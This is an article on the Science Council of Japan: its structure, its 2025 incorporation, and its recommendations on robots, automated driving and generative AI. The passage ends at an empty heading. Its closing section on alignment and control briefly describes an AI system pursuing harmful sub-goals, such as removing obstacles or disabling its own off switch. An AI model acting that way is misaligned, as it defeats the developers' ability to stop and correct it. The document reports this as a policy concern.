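# The Science Council of Japan's recommendations on artificial intelligence, robotics and society

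## What the Science Council of Japan is and what its recommendations can do

The Science Council of Japan (Nihon Gakujutsu Kaigi) is the body that by law represents the country's scientists at home and abroad. Its members come from every field, including philosophy, law, physics and engineering. The Council has published recommendations on robots (2014 and 2020), automated driving (2023) and generative AI (2025). Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, produces text, images, sound or other content.

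None of these documents binds the government. They matter because no other institution in Japan has a legal mandate to state what scientists of all disciplines think, and because the Council took up generative AI in 2025, the year Japan passed its first general law on AI, the AI Promotion Act. But a document may have the backing of the whole Council or of only one subcommittee, and the meanings of the document labels have changed over time.

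### Purpose and structure

The founding law dates from July 1948, and the Council first met in January 1949. Its purpose under Article 2 was to advance science and bring it into public administration, industry and people's lives, according to the Council's overview of its activities (2026). Remorse over scientists' service to the war effort was also a reason for setting up the Council, according to *Incorporation of the Science Council* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

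Until the end of September 2026 the Council was an organ of the Cabinet Office, funded by the treasury. Mamoru Mitsuishi, its president from 2023 to 2026, nevertheless called it "independent of the government" in *The Science Council of Japan and its initiatives*. This was fair in that the members chose most of what they studied. Its independence was weakest in the appointment of members. At first scientists elected them by public vote. From 1984 learned societies put candidates forward, and from 2005 sitting members proposed their own successors, but the prime minister formally appointed them.

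The Council had 210 members under this system. They served six-year terms, with half replaced every three years, and retired at 70. About 2,000 associate members shared the committee work. The members sat in three sections: humanities and social sciences, life sciences, and physical sciences and engineering. The general assembly, normally held twice a year, was the highest authority. Between assemblies, a 16-person executive board met every month. It consisted of the president, three vice-presidents and four officers from each section.

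Most of the Council's documents start in its thirty standing committees, which each cover a field such as informatics, mechanical engineering or philosophy, and in their subcommittees. The Council also sets up temporary committees for particular social questions, as it did for automated driving.

### The kinds of document

The Council's annual report for 2024–25 (2025) distinguishes eight kinds of document. Two of them, the reply and the answer, respond to questions from the government or other public bodies, and two more are the request and the statement. The other four, in descending order of weight, are these:

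- The statutory recommendation (*kankoku*), in which the Council strongly urges the government to carry something out.
- The recommendation (*teigen*), a proposal to the government, other institutions and the public, made from a viewpoint that spans the disciplines.
- The opinion (*kenkai*), a proposal or view from a specialist standpoint, in the name of a committee or subcommittee.
- The report (*hokoku*), the results of a committee's deliberations, again in the committee's own name.

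Committees also produce "records", which are not among the eight kinds and do not express an official view. The Council's website lists them with committee business, separately from the recommendations and reports.

Even the Council's strongest instrument, the statutory recommendation, can delay a determined government but not stop it. The Council issued only one in its 25th term, from October 2020 to September 2023, along with 27 reports, 37 opinions and eight ordinary recommendations. That statutory recommendation, issued in April 2023, was about the government's plans to reorganise the Council itself, not about AI. The government held back the amendment it was then preparing, but two months later the cabinet put turning the Council into a corporation separate from the state on the agenda, and this became law in 2025 over the Council's objections.

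A recommendation works by persuasion, so its influence depends on who reads it. The Council presents some recommendations directly to government advisers. In January 2025, for example, it presented its November 2024 recommendation on science policy to an expert panel of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the government's science-policy body. At a meeting in Kyoto in October 2025, the Council's leaders agreed with the heads of the British, French, German and American academies that advisers should offer society options and evidence rather than a single correct answer.

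### From proposal to publication

The Informatics Committee produced the 2025 recommendation on generative AI. A committee or subcommittee that wants to publish a recommendation first submits its topic to a scientific advice panel under the executive board. The panel comments on the topic and checks it against what the Council has published over the previous ten years, then comments again once there is an outline. Two rounds were slow, so during the 26th term (October 2023 to September 2026) the Council let committees submit the topic and outline together for a single round of advice.

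The committee then writes its draft, and the panel reviews it much as referees review a journal article. By autumn 2025 the panel was handling more than fifty drafts of various kinds. A recommendation that passes goes to the executive board for approval. On 27 November 2025, for instance, the board approved two recommendations on research assessment and research capacity, according to the Council's notice of that meeting (2025), and the Council published them the same day. The recommendation on generative AI was also approved and published on a single day, 27 February 2025.

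Opinions have a shorter route because the panel itself gives the final approval. Speed has been a concern for years. Outside evaluators told the Council that quick advice was more valuable than consensus advice, even if it only set out several arguments side by side. In response, the Council reminded its committees that an opinion may contain differing views.

The drafting committee must give the panel a follow-up report one year after publication. For a recommendation, it must also submit an impact report within three years. Both are self-assessments, which limits their value as evidence that anyone acted on the advice.

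The word *teigen* (recommendation) has changed meaning. Until about 2021, committees and subcommittees could publish recommendations in their own names. The Council now issues recommendations in its own name, and a committee that wants to make a proposal under its name writes an opinion instead. The Council's published lists reflect this change. They name the issuing committee for each opinion and report but not for recommendations, and the list of opinions goes back only to November 2022.

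The robotics recommendations of 2014 and 2020 are closer in standing to a present-day opinion, because specialists made them and the Council as a whole did not sign them. The recommendations of 2023 and 2025 are in the name of the whole Council. If they are broader or more cautious than the earlier ones, part of the reason may be that more people had to agree to them.

### The refusal of 2020 and the law of 2025

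In October 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga declined to appoint six of the Council's nominees for membership and gave no reason. The general assembly immediately asked for an explanation and for the six to be appointed, and repeated the demand in April 2021. In January 2022 Suga's successor, Fumio Kishida, told the Council's president, Takaaki Kajita, that Suga had made a final decision as the appointing authority and that the procedure was over. The Council never accepted this. In October 2023 the government appointed all 105 nominees in the next round. The six had still not been appointed when the terms they would have served ended in September 2026, as Shimbun Akahata reported in *Science Council Becomes a Corporation* (2026).

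By then the argument had moved from the six people to the Council itself. In June 2023 the cabinet decided to consider making the Council a legal body separate from the state. A minister made this the plan in December 2023, an expert panel worked out the details a year later, and the government sent a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, in March 2025.

The government presented the change as a gain in independence. The Cabinet Office's outline of the law said the aim was the best academy in the world, with full independence, self-directed development, transparency and proper governance. The Cabinet Office also argued that the Council could expand its activities and budget only with public support, which required timely advice that considered society's needs and what was practical. Part of this argument is strong, because a prime minister who does not appoint the members cannot block their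 appointment.

The Council objected to other parts of the package. At its April 2025 assembly, it adopted a statement and a resolution calling for amendments. In the Diet, its representatives raised concerns about the new evaluation committee, how the first members and those joining three years later would be chosen, and the security of the Council's funding. The Diet passed the bill unchanged on 11 June 2025, with the votes of the Liberal Democratic Party, Komeito and the Japan Innovation Party. Six former presidents of the Council, including Kajita, called on the prime minister to protect its autonomy under the new law (Japan Press, 2025).

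Committees in both houses attached resolutions to the law calling on the government to respect the Council's independence, fund it adequately, give weight to its advice and explain the refusals of 2020 to the public. The resolutions express the will of the Diet but have no legal force. The government did nothing to explain the refusals before the Council became a corporation, according to a Kyodo dispatch in Saitama Shimbun, *Science Council of Japan Launches as a Corporation* (2026).

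The council continued to give advice during the dispute. On 12 June 2025, the day after the vote, Mitsuishi visited Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba and gave him joint statements by the academies of the G7 countries, including one on advanced technology and data security.

### What changed on 1 October 2026

On that day the Council became a special corporation, a legal person that the state sets up by statute. It started with 229 members, 104 from the old Council and 125 new, and the new maximum is 250. Members can now serve until age 75 and have a second six-year term.

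The largest change is that the Council now chooses its own members, with no formal role for the prime minister. The first intake was a partial exception. A special committee picked the 125 candidates, and to choose that committee the Council's president had to consult two people designated by the prime minister: the head of the Japan Academy, an honorary society for distinguished scholars, and a full-time member of the government's science-policy body. Mitsuishi's *State of Preparations for Incorporation* reports 855 outside nominations. The Council's executive board and general assembly then had to approve the list. The prime minister therefore had an indirect say in who sat on the committee, which critics had reason to notice, though this is much less than a veto over individual candidates.

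The government now has a larger role in overseeing the Council. Under the old rules, the Council ran its own yearly review by outside evaluators. Now the prime minister appoints auditors, and an evaluation committee sits in the Cabinet Office. The Council itself has two advisory committees of outsiders, one on management and one on the selection of members. It must also draw up medium-term and yearly plans and assess itself against them. Shimbun Akahata's editorial described these bodies as layer upon layer of openings for government interference. The newspaper belongs to a political party and opposes the law, but its list of the new bodies largely matches the Council's.

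The treasury used to pay the Council's costs. The government now pays a subsidy of whatever amount it considers necessary, and the Council has been studying how to raise outside funds.

The Council still has its formal power to advise. The law still describes it as the representative body of Japan's scientists and provides for replies to government questions, and the Diet's resolutions are based on the assumption that statutory recommendations will continue. The law also obliges the state to show constant regard for the Council's autonomy. But the Council's subsidy depends on the government's judgement, and a government committee evaluates its performance, so it may hesitate to publish something unwelcome without anyone outside knowing.

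Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara hoped that the new body would help turn early research in science and technology into practical uses and make Japan a "new technology nation", whereas its new president, Kazuto Kato, an emeritus professor of Osaka University, promised to defend the independence of scholarship. Kato said that AI was among the subjects that need ethical and social study informed by history as well as scientific knowledge, and that the Council's range of disciplines was its strength in such work.

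### The documents on AI and robots

The old Council issued every document below. Dates from 2023 onward come from the Council's overview, its list of opinions and its list of documents from the 26th term. The first opinion deals with the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) that technology raises.

| Date | Subject or title | Category | Issuing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Robots | Recommendation (older rules) | Committee or subcommittee |
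| 2020 | Robots | Recommendation (older rules) | Committee or subcommittee |
| 26 May 2023 | *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues in Automated Driving* | Opinion | Temporary committee on automated driving and next-generation mobility |
| 15 September 2023 (approval) | Automated driving in society and next-generation mobility | Recommendation | The Council |
| 19 September 2023 | *Toward a Safe and Secure Digital Society* | Opinion | Subcommittee of the Informatics Committee |
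| 26 September 2023 | Statistics within university teaching of data science and AI | Opinion | Subcommittee of the Mathematical Sciences Committee |
| 27 February 2025 | *Towards a Society that Embraces and Utilizes Generative AI* | Recommendation | The Council |
| 11 May 2026 | Training of managers in the era of AI | Opinion | Subcommittee of the Business Administration Committee |

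## The recommendations on robots and automated driving, 2014 to 2023

The Robotics Subcommittee of the Mechanical Engineering Committee wrote both of the Council's robotics recommendations. Its members were mostly engineers, with a few from other fields such as nursing. A much broader group wrote the 2023 recommendation on automated driving, which devotes far more of its text to ethics, law and the public.

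### 2014: developing robots with the people who use them

*Solving Social Problems with Robots and Advancing the Research behind It* (2014) starts from Japan's failure to get its own robots into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant quickly after the 2011 accident. Japan had led the world in much of robotics since the 1990s, but the first robots to enter the plant were American machines built for the military, and Japanese robots arrived later.

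The subcommittee blamed the way Japan developed robots rather than the quality of its research. The US military had paid for development and offered manufacturers a market of thousands of machines, and soldiers had repeatedly tested them in the field. Germany and France had permanent organisations that developed robots for nuclear accidents and trained operators. Japan's projects of the early 2000s had ended with prototypes, and in 2011 university researchers volunteered to adapt experimental machines in a hurry. The subcommittee saw the same pattern in medicine. An American company had surgeons and leading roboticists refine a surgical robot together and sold more than 3,000, but Japan approved the robot nine years after the United States did.

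All these foreign cases are successes, and the subcommittee did not look for projects that had worked closely with users and failed. Military money also supported both the disaster robots and the surgical one, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from working with users.

The subcommittee's remedy was "robotics developed jointly with society" (*shakai kyōsō robotikusu*). A typical Japanese programme set a goal, spent a few years on components, assembled them, held a demonstration and ended. This suits a device that always does the same thing. But how useful a care robot is depends on the patient, the room and the way the staff organise their work, and some of this changes once the robot arrives. Nobody can specify it all in advance. Developers should therefore put early versions into use, improve them and repeat the cycle quickly, in one group with users, managers, investors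 and suppliers. The group should also redesign the work itself around the robot. The subcommittee made three proposals:

1. Establish this way of working and keep it going for the long term.
2. Create state research programmes that suit it, and reform the rules that hold robots back.
3. Give researchers proper credit for building and deploying whole systems, and train more people to do it.

The first two are mainly for the government, the third for universities and learned societies.

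The subcommittee expected use in the field to expose technical problems for basic research to solve, and the results to make new uses possible. It therefore wanted steady funding for components and basic robotics alongside the deployment projects. Those projects would have no fixed performance targets. Funders would judge them by what the robots did for users, and the technology and even the participants could change during a project.

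The third proposal addresses a weakness in this plan. Researchers who combine existing parts into a working system have trouble showing what is new about it, so they publish less, win fewer grants and struggle to get promoted. The subcommittee admitted that fair criteria would be hard to devise because every site has different aims and conditions.

The subcommittee treated law mainly as an obstacle. Autonomous robots could not use public roads in Japan without special permission, while Google's cars had covered 700,000 miles in tests by April 2014. Workplace safety law hindered the use of robots that help people with their work, and robots that recognise and record people might break privacy law. The subcommittee wanted special zones exempt from such rules, ideally a whole town, with the residents' prior agreement. The only ethical issue it discussed was the military use of research, where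 it took the Council's code of conduct for granted. It did not discuss whether people might be afraid of robots.

### 2020: correcting what people believe

Six years later the subcommittee was more concerned with the public. It expected robots with AI to spread because sensors and computers had become cheap and machine learning had improved, and many people misunderstood these robots. It made its case in *Understanding Robots and AI and Training People for a Better Near Future* (2020), the draft it submitted to the Council's executive board. Mitsuishi, later the Council's president, was a member of the subcommittee. The recommendation dates from July 2020, according to the summary of the Robotics Subcommittee's seventh meeting of the 26th term (2025).

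The first misunderstanding was that robots and AI are the same thing. The subcommittee defined AI as software that learns from large amounts of data and uses statistics to find a plausible answer. A robot is a physical system of sensors, computers and actuators (the parts that produce movement), and AI may be part of its software. People who confuse the two expect too much of robots whenever AI improves, but a much better robot also needs new sensors, actuators and mechanisms.

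The difference also matters for safety. AI makes mistakes, particularly on problems that nobody has clearly defined, and those mistakes are more dangerous when the AI controls a heavy, moving robot. The subcommittee advised limiting where autonomous robots work and, for robots controlled by an operator, leaving the final decision to a human.

It also aimed to correct fears that come from science fiction. But it acknowledged that robots and AI might take people's jobs, perhaps too fast for anyone to prepare, and warned that mass production of lethal autonomous weapons was already technically possible.

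There were two proposals, both about education:

1. *For users, including public officials.* Researchers should explain how people might use a technology when a project starts, and what came of it when the project ends. Universities should teach the basics of robots and AI, including their limits and ethics, to students in other fields. For medicine, nursing and care, the subcommittee called this essential.
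2. *For future developers.* Schools and universities should offer a continuous path from primary education onward. It would combine mechanical and electrical engineering, informatics and materials science with some ethics and law. The state should fund a national project to train such people.

The subcommittee did not address these recommendations to any particular ministry. In answer to a question on a form that went to the board with the draft, the chair, Sadao Kawamura, said it had no specific department in mind. He explained that education was basically the education ministry's business, but robots and AI concerned every field. This is reasonable, but it left no particular ministry to reply.

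The 2020 draft also gives some evidence of what the 2014 recommendation achieved. The Robotics Society of Japan had created a separate section for practical and integrated systems, with its own criteria for reviewing papers. But the section had produced few papers, and universities still tended to rate such work poorly.

### 2023: automated driving in a shrinking country

The Council had already published two recommendations on automated driving. In 2017 it warned against exaggerated expectations, and in August 2020 it called for more attention to ethics and social science without saying in detail what anyone should do. The third, *Designing Society by Implementation of Automated Driving for Future Generation Mobility* (2023), was supposed to lead to action. Masao Nagai, an adviser to the Japan Automobile Research Institute, chaired the committee, and the institute's president was one of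 its secretaries. The committee also included scholars of law, medicine and sociology.

Engineers grade automated driving by levels. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver remains responsible. At Level 3 the system drives under set conditions and a person takes over when alerted. At Level 4 the system drives alone under set conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue. Japan legalised Level 3 in 2019 and Level 4 in 2022, and the government wanted driverless services in 50 places by 2025 and at least 100 by 2027. According to the full Japanese text of the recommendation, the only two systems that counted as Level 3 at the time were a Honda car in motorway traffic jams and some remotely supervised golf carts in the town of Eiheiji. The committee did not expect fully automated private cars for some time, so it concentrated on buses and similar services.

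Its three proposals give work to the state, industry, local governments and residents:

1. The state should draw up national ethical guidelines for automated driving together with industry, local governments and citizens, and everyone involved should keep the ethical, legal and social issues under review.
2. The state should decide what transport a shrinking population needs, and each area should plan for its own circumstances.
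3. Government and industry should set clear safety goals and affordable design targets. They should also spread driver-assistance technology without waiting for full automation.

The second proposal is based on a forecast that Japan's population will fall below 100 million in 2056. As passenger numbers fall, fewer buses run, and old people who cannot get around by bus keep driving. A passenger may pay 200 yen for a ride that needs several thousand yen in subsidy. In the text that went to the executive board, the committee guessed that the public would accept a subsidy of about 1,000 yen a ride but not 7,000.

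For the near future, the committee mostly proposed shared taxis that people book as they need them, with human drivers. The city of Chino had replaced 13 bus routes with such a service, which had 8,000 stops. In mountain villages, the drivers might also deliver parcels. The committee did not say whether people have a right to transport, because somebody would have to pay for it, but it wanted a benchmark for the minimum level of transport. It also wanted planners to count benefits outside the transport budget. The city of Toyama, for example, estimated that a travel pass for older people saved 1.82 billion yen a year in medical costs, though it calculated this from extra walking and did not measure a fall in spending.

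The committee's main concern about vehicles was cost. The first approved Level 3 car was a luxury model at about twice the price of an ordinary car, and the automated system added roughly half as much again. Every extra safety requirement can mean more sensors and slower adoption. The committee therefore asked whether an automated car should match an attentive average driver or a highly trained one. It wanted an early decision but did not make one itself. Nagai phrased the question as "How safe is safe enough?", in English, in slides for a public forum the next day.

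The answer may be easier for small local buses. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed, so a vehicle with a quarter of the mass, travelling at 20 km/h instead of 100, has one hundredth of the energy (1/4 × (1/5)²). The committee argued that the requirements for such a bus's sensors and brakes are therefore much less demanding, and that makers should design the bus for that purpose instead of converting existing vehicles.

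### When a bus with no driver has an accident

If a cyclist swerves in front of a driverless bus, hard braking would save the cyclist but could injure passengers or cause the vehicle behind to hit the bus. The committee found such cases more useful than the trolley problem, in which a vehicle without brakes must hit one person or another, because automated vehicles have back-up brakes and total brake failure should be extremely rare.

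The transport ministry's 2018 safety guidelines require automated vehicles not to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents. This requirement covers accidents that are mainly the vehicle's fault. Here the cyclist is mainly at fault, and it is unclear how much the bus must do to protect the cyclist. If past accidents were enough to make the swerve foreseeable, the bus would have to slow to a crawl at every junction, even on a priority road. The committee thought this would be excessive.

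Someone therefore has to decide how hard the bus should brake, weighing the cyclist's safety against the passengers', and neither the law nor the guidelines settle the question. The committee wanted ethical guidelines early because, until society has made that choice, engineers do not know what to aim for and it is hard to judge afterwards whether they did their job.

Germany had set out 20 ethical rules in 2017, and a European Commission expert group had made 20 recommendations in 2020. The committee wanted Japan to have its own guidelines because ethics depends partly on culture, but it did not say which Japanese values would lead to different rules.

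The committee examined responsibility in more detail in its earlier opinion, *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues in Automated Driving* (2023). The closest precedent it discussed was a crash on the Tomei Expressway in April 2018. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes, a car operating at Level 2 continued into motorcycles that had stopped after an earlier accident, killing one person. The driver had been asleep, but the defence blamed the driver-assistance system. The Yokohama District Court convicted the driver in 2020, reasoning that the accident would not have happened if the driver had been awake. The committee complained that nobody had properly examined the system's role.

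At Level 4, a court would have no driver to hold responsible for an accident. The law requires a designated supervisor for each driverless service but does not make clear who is responsible if an accident happens. The opinion explains that a vehicle cannot be a criminal defendant, so lawmakers would have to define the duties of the people involved. In civil law, the software's developers might have to pay damages under product liability, although the committee hoped that insurance would cover most cases. With no driver to question, investigators would need to rely on the vehicle's recorded data. The committee also wanted Japan to consider keeping safety investigations separate from prosecutions, presumably because engineers who fear a trial will tell investigators less.

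The committee showed that the existing rules leave a gap and described the order in which to fill it. It did not say who would be responsible for the passenger's injury, and left that decision to the state.

### What became of the opinion

The committee published the opinion less than four months before the recommendation. It had proposed the topic in June 2022, and review and approval took another 11 months, according to the Council's progress table. The recommendation took less than eight months, though it needed more stages of review.

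The opinion then became the basis of the recommendation's chapter on ethics and law, which repeats some passages word for word. The whole Council was now making arguments that had previously appeared only in the committee's name. The recommendation omits the opinion's references to the Tomei case and to separating safety investigations from prosecutions. It proposes only further study of how to pursue responsibility and when to exempt developers from it. Its proposals also leave out privacy and data security, which were among the opinion's main points.

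The Council may have been more cautious than the committee. According to the summary of the planning subcommittee's eighth meeting (2023), Nagai told colleagues in February 2023 that the conditions for issuing recommendations had become stricter. A simpler explanation is that the draft was too long. It was already 21 pages at that meeting, not counting references, and the subcommittee knew it had to cut.

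### Public concern and the design of the technology

In 2014 the Robotics Subcommittee wanted ordinary people to influence the design of robots, but only as users. If a nurse found a robot awkward to use, that would be a reason to rebuild it. People who only had to live near robots could accept or refuse a special zone, but had no other part in the plan.

The 2020 recommendation mostly attributes public concern to a lack of knowledge. The subcommittee expected that explanations from researchers would relieve unnecessary fears and that engineers would learn more about what users needed. In one passage, it wrote that engineers alone cannot decide how much a robot should do by itself, because the answer depends on what kind of society people want. But it proposed only ways to inform the public, without a way for the public to make that decision.

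The automated driving committee, by contrast, described public acceptance as a collective attitude that can change quickly after a single accident, which suggests that better information cannot secure it permanently. In the opinion, it noted that experts and citizens often disagree about what the problem is. It wanted two-way discussions in each area because surveys and publicity would not reveal this disagreement. Some of the concerns it foresaw directly affect design, such as how hard a bus brakes and how a driverless vehicle replaces eye contact with pedestrians.

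The committee's favourite example, the town of Sakai, is less convincing. Sakai has run Level 2 automated buses at about 20 km/h since November 2020. The committee wrote that residents stopped parking on the street and gave land for bus stops, that other traffic slowed down, and that the town was proud of the buses. Its source was an article by the town's mayor, Masahiro Hashimoto, who had reason to present the project well. Even if his account is accurate, it describes residents changing their habits to suit the buses.

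The committee also largely assumed that driverless services should be introduced. Specialists in robot ethics had said at a meeting in September 2021 that people should discuss whether to introduce automated driving at all. The opinion mentions this, but neither document includes such a discussion among its proposals. The recommendation compares the risks of introducing the technology with the risks of doing without it, mainly to point out that existing transport problems would remain without it. Public concern could therefore change how driverless services worked, but the committee gave it little chance to prevent their introduction.

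### The robotics recommendation in preparation

In February 2025 the Robotics Subcommittee was planning a successor to its 2020 recommendation. Its chair, Fumihito Arai, said that the earlier aims had not all been met, according to the summary of the subcommittee's sixth meeting (2025). Members wanted to study how living things use their bodies intelligently, as an alternative to robots that depend on huge amounts of data and energy. Some also worried that discussion of robot ethics had not gone deep enough and suggested that the new document make readers more aware of the subject.

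A month later the subcommittee chose a working title, *Creating a Robotics for a Sustainable and Inclusive Society*, and divided the outline into five parts, covering what society expects of robotics, the state of the field, components, intelligence and intelligent control. None was specifically about ethics or law. The outline was due around June 2025, before a forum planned for 2 September to hear from citizens and organisations. The subcommittee had apparently not published a recommendation when the Council's 26th term ended in September 2026, and the Council's documents from that term include none on robotics.

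## The 2025 recommendation on generative AI

*Towards a Society that Embraces and Utilizes Generative AI* (2025) is the Council's most detailed document on AI. The official English version is a four-page summary of the full Japanese text, which has 35 pages of argument and ends with twelve proposals. Its basic position is that generative AI shows no sign of slowing down anywhere in the world, and that Japan should therefore press ahead with research and use, take precautions against the risks, and lead the world in designing a society where people and AI live together.

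### The authors and an earlier attempt

The ten members of the Informatics Committee, all from the Council's section for physical sciences and engineering, led the work. Another 23 people contributed, most of them computer scientists. They also included law professors, such as Naoto Ikegai and Takeshi Maeda, and people from companies. Two of these, Daisuke Okanohara of Preferred Networks and Yoshihisa Ijiri of SB Intuitions, work for companies that develop language models. The recommendation is in the name of the whole Council, but none of the 33 people listed holds a post in philosophy, economics or education.

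Some contributors had a stake in the proposals. Sadao Kurohashi, one of the committee's secretaries, directs the National Institute of Informatics, which runs LLM-jp. The committee named LLM-jp as Japan's example of open AI development and asked the state to support such work. Kurohashi also had a broader reason for wanting openness. In slides from July 2024, he argued that problems such as climate change and inequality need people of many backgrounds to work together, which requires open data and open science.

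The committee had already considered AI through its subcommittee on problems created by information technology, which held a symposium for 265 people in August 2017. *Record of the Subcommittee on Problems Created by IT* (2017) notes widespread fears that AI would escape human control and take skilled jobs. One speaker, Hiroto Yasuura of Kyushu University, asked whether product liability could work for AI. The law makes manufacturers liable on the assumption that they understand how their products work, and it was unclear whether anyone could explain AI software well enough. The subcommittee ran out of time to write a recommendation and published only this record.

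Shinji Shimojo, a member of that subcommittee, chaired the committee in 2025. On 17 July 2025, the subcommittee also organised a public symposium on the new recommendation. According to the programme, the writers were to present their chapters, and other speakers were to cover robots and the use of AI in animation studios.

The committee did most of the writing between August and October 2024. It left out military uses and, for the most part, anything that connects AI to the physical world, such as automated driving and medical robots.

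### Features, risks and benefits

The committee saw three features in generative AI:

- *Comprehensiveness:* it affects every academic field, every industry and society as a whole.
- *Innovativeness:* it may reach an intellectual level at which it can coexist with humans.
- *Acceleration:* its progress keeps getting faster.

The committee concluded that nobody could predict what a society shared with AI would look like. This later became a reason not to set rules in advance.

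The recommendation's list of risks starts with hallucination, in which a model produces false statements. It also includes fraud and propaganda using fake media, dangerous or discriminatory answers, leaks of confidential information, and hacking. The committee gave real examples of fake media, including a video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender.

The legal risks include defamation and copyright infringement. Training a model on copyrighted works is generally lawful in Japan, but its output may infringe copyright if it both draws on an existing work and resembles it. Imitating an artist's style may be lawful but still discourage the artist from working. The committee also worried that, over time, people who rely heavily on one model may absorb the values in its training, and that software that simulates conversations with the dead may change how people think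 about death.

The committee expected AI to relieve labour shortages and long working hours by taking over research, paperwork and data entry. It thought AI translation would help Japan especially, because Japanese is so different from other languages. Chatbots could take abusive calls in place of call-centre staff. Scientists could search through far more hypotheses, and students could discuss a subject with AI when no classmate was available.

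These are mostly expectations, and the committee did not estimate how much time or labour AI would save. It said that customer support and data entry jobs were at risk, and that the value of physical work in farming, manufacturing and care would rise.

### Research and operation

The case for a national strategy starts with the cost of training AI models. The computing power used to train leading models had been doubling every six months, a 16-fold increase every two years. The computing power that a given sum buys only doubles in that time, so spending on training was growing about eightfold every two years. The committee cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

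Money is not enough, because much of the know-how is unpublished and published papers can be wrong. In one case, developers followed an incorrect figure in a paper and their large model performed badly, a problem that smaller trials could not have revealed. This is a good reason to share methods openly, at least among researchers who cannot afford to repeat each other's mistakes.

The committee made three proposals on research and development:

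1. The state should make generative AI a national strategy, fund it and give particular support to open research.
2. It should expand data, computing power and international exchange. This includes opening public data, encouraging companies to share theirs, and building data infrastructure that protects privacy.
3. Developers should be transparent about training data and methods. Japan should also draw up guidelines for design and evaluation, and take part in making international rules.

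The committee wanted developers to provide enough information about training data for others to understand a model and check for copyright problems. But it did not say who should receive the information or what would happen to a developer that refused. It also acknowledged that complete transparency would help attackers, but did not say how much developers should disclose.

The recommendation's more technical proposals concern how AI models are operated. Developers should be able to prove that nobody has tampered with a model before delivery, and systems could combine several models so that they still work if one is compromised. Organisations should examine a model's technical and ethical effects before using it, and be ready to respond quickly to problems.

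The committee relied on international standards for foreign models because, it wrote, domestic law does not apply to them. That claim is too broad, because Japan's data protection law, for example, covers foreign companies that handle personal data to serve people in Japan.

The last proposal in this group is to use AI first on the most important problems, such as the environment and inequality, instead of leaving its use to the market. The committee suggested incentives and regulatory measures, including deregulation, but did not say who would set the priorities.

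### The argument for agile governance

Agile governance means that government, companies and others keep adjusting the rules instead of fixing them in detail beforehand. Hiroki Habuka, who presented this part at the symposium, is a professor at Kyoto University's law school and runs a company called Smart Governance. The argument has four premises:

1. The risks are so varied, and the technology changes so quickly, that nobody can predict which risks will matter.
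2. The best protection combines technical safeguards with company procedures, and it depends on the use. Detailed instructions for making a poison are dangerous in a general chatbot but may be useful to research chemists.
3. Conventional regulation lays down detailed duties and prohibitions, and companies simply follow them.
4. Japan should actively develop and use generative AI.

The committee concluded that Japan should flexibly combine guidelines with binding law. Each company would weigh the risks it creates, choose a balance of values and decide how to achieve it. It would then report its measures to the public and the government, and improve them in response to their comments. The government would open its rule-making to the public from the start, explain how existing law applies and share good practice.

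The first premise is well supported. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law classified systems by their use, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. But these additions also show that legislators can update a binding law.

The third premise is the weakest, because not all firm duties are detailed. A duty to report serious accidents, keep records or compensate victims does not become outdated when the technology changes. The argument therefore applies only to detailed technical rules.

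Companies that decide for themselves how to balance competing values may favour their own interests. The committee replied that companies must do more than the rules require. They should assess risks themselves, disclose enough information to government and citizens, and have top managers take responsibility. Binding law would still be used alongside these measures.

That reply is incomplete because the committee proposed no penalty for a company that discloses too little, and the public cannot comment on what it does not know. The committee also supported new regulation only if the risk is serious enough and the rules do not single out AI for harsher treatment. In its chapter on industry, it called for stronger regulation where lives are at stake and described third-party certification as urgent, but the twelve proposals include neither.

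### If a chatbot defames someone

The committee wanted investigations to explain an accident and prevent the next one, instead of putting all the blame on one person or organisation. The automated driving committee similarly suggested separating safety investigations from prosecutions.

Suppose a news site runs a chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot falsely tells anyone who asks about a certain town councillor that she went to prison for bribery. The committee discussed a similar real case, in which an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI.

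The committee thought this might count as public defamation under existing Japanese law, even though the chatbot answers one user at a time, because anyone can get the same answer by asking the same question. But the councillor would probably have to sue and work out whether the site or the developer was responsible.

The proposed system would work roughly as follows:

1. *Correction.* The companies correct the answer quickly and, if necessary, publish a notice. The law has already settled what proof the councillor must provide.
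2. *Investigation.* Both companies hand over their records. Investigators look for the cause, which could be false training data, the model's guesswork or a missing check on its output.
3. *Sanctions.* A company that met a recognised standard might face no criminal penalty or administrative fine. One that supplied information and helped find the cause might have its penalty reduced or waived.
4. *Redress.* The councillor receives compensation quickly and cheaply.

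The committee did not say who would investigate, which standard would count or who would pay. Its examples of leniency cover only criminal penalties and fines, so the councillor could presumably still claim damages. If both companies met the standard and the chatbot defamed her anyway, she can count on compensation only if the scheme pays without proof of fault, and the committee did not say whether it would.

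Leniency is meant to make companies cooperate, but it gives them a reason to do so only if they would otherwise face a real penalty. The English summary includes investigations and redress but omits leniency. The Council's flyer for the public omits all three.

### Human-level AI, alignment and control

The committee expected AI to coexist with humans intellectually, and soon to do complex office work automatically and about as well as people do. It did not discuss what would happen if AI exceeded human abilities in general. It came closest in the chapter on science, where it considered AI that carries out a whole research project by itself. It wanted such systems to explain every step in a form that people can understand and reuse.

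The recommendation defined alignment as a model's ability to produce content that fits human values, ethics and demands. The main method is fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of answers. For instance, the National Institute of Informatics built a set of safety examples, *AnswerCarefully*, covering 12 kinds of harm, from hate speech to leaking state secrets.

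Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but the committee acknowledged that complete safety is impossible in principle because nobody can fully see how the model works or restrict its output in advance. Developers therefore also need to filter inputs and outputs and use "red teaming", in which testers attack the model before release. The committee noted that ideas of prejudice change over time, but it did not say whose values should count when people disagree.

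The recommendation briefly discusses the risk of losing control of AI. An AI system that pursues a goal breaks it into smaller goals, and some of these may be harmful. It might remove whatever is in its way or disable its own off switch, even if its developers set the original goal correctly. The committee wrote that safeguards could not cover every such case.

The committee proposed guidelines, research and joint work on technical solutions to address this danger. It did not propose government approval before release, limits on what AI systems may do by themselves, or conditions under which developers should stop. These are large omissions, given that the committee admitted safeguards would have gaps.

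### What later progress has overtaken

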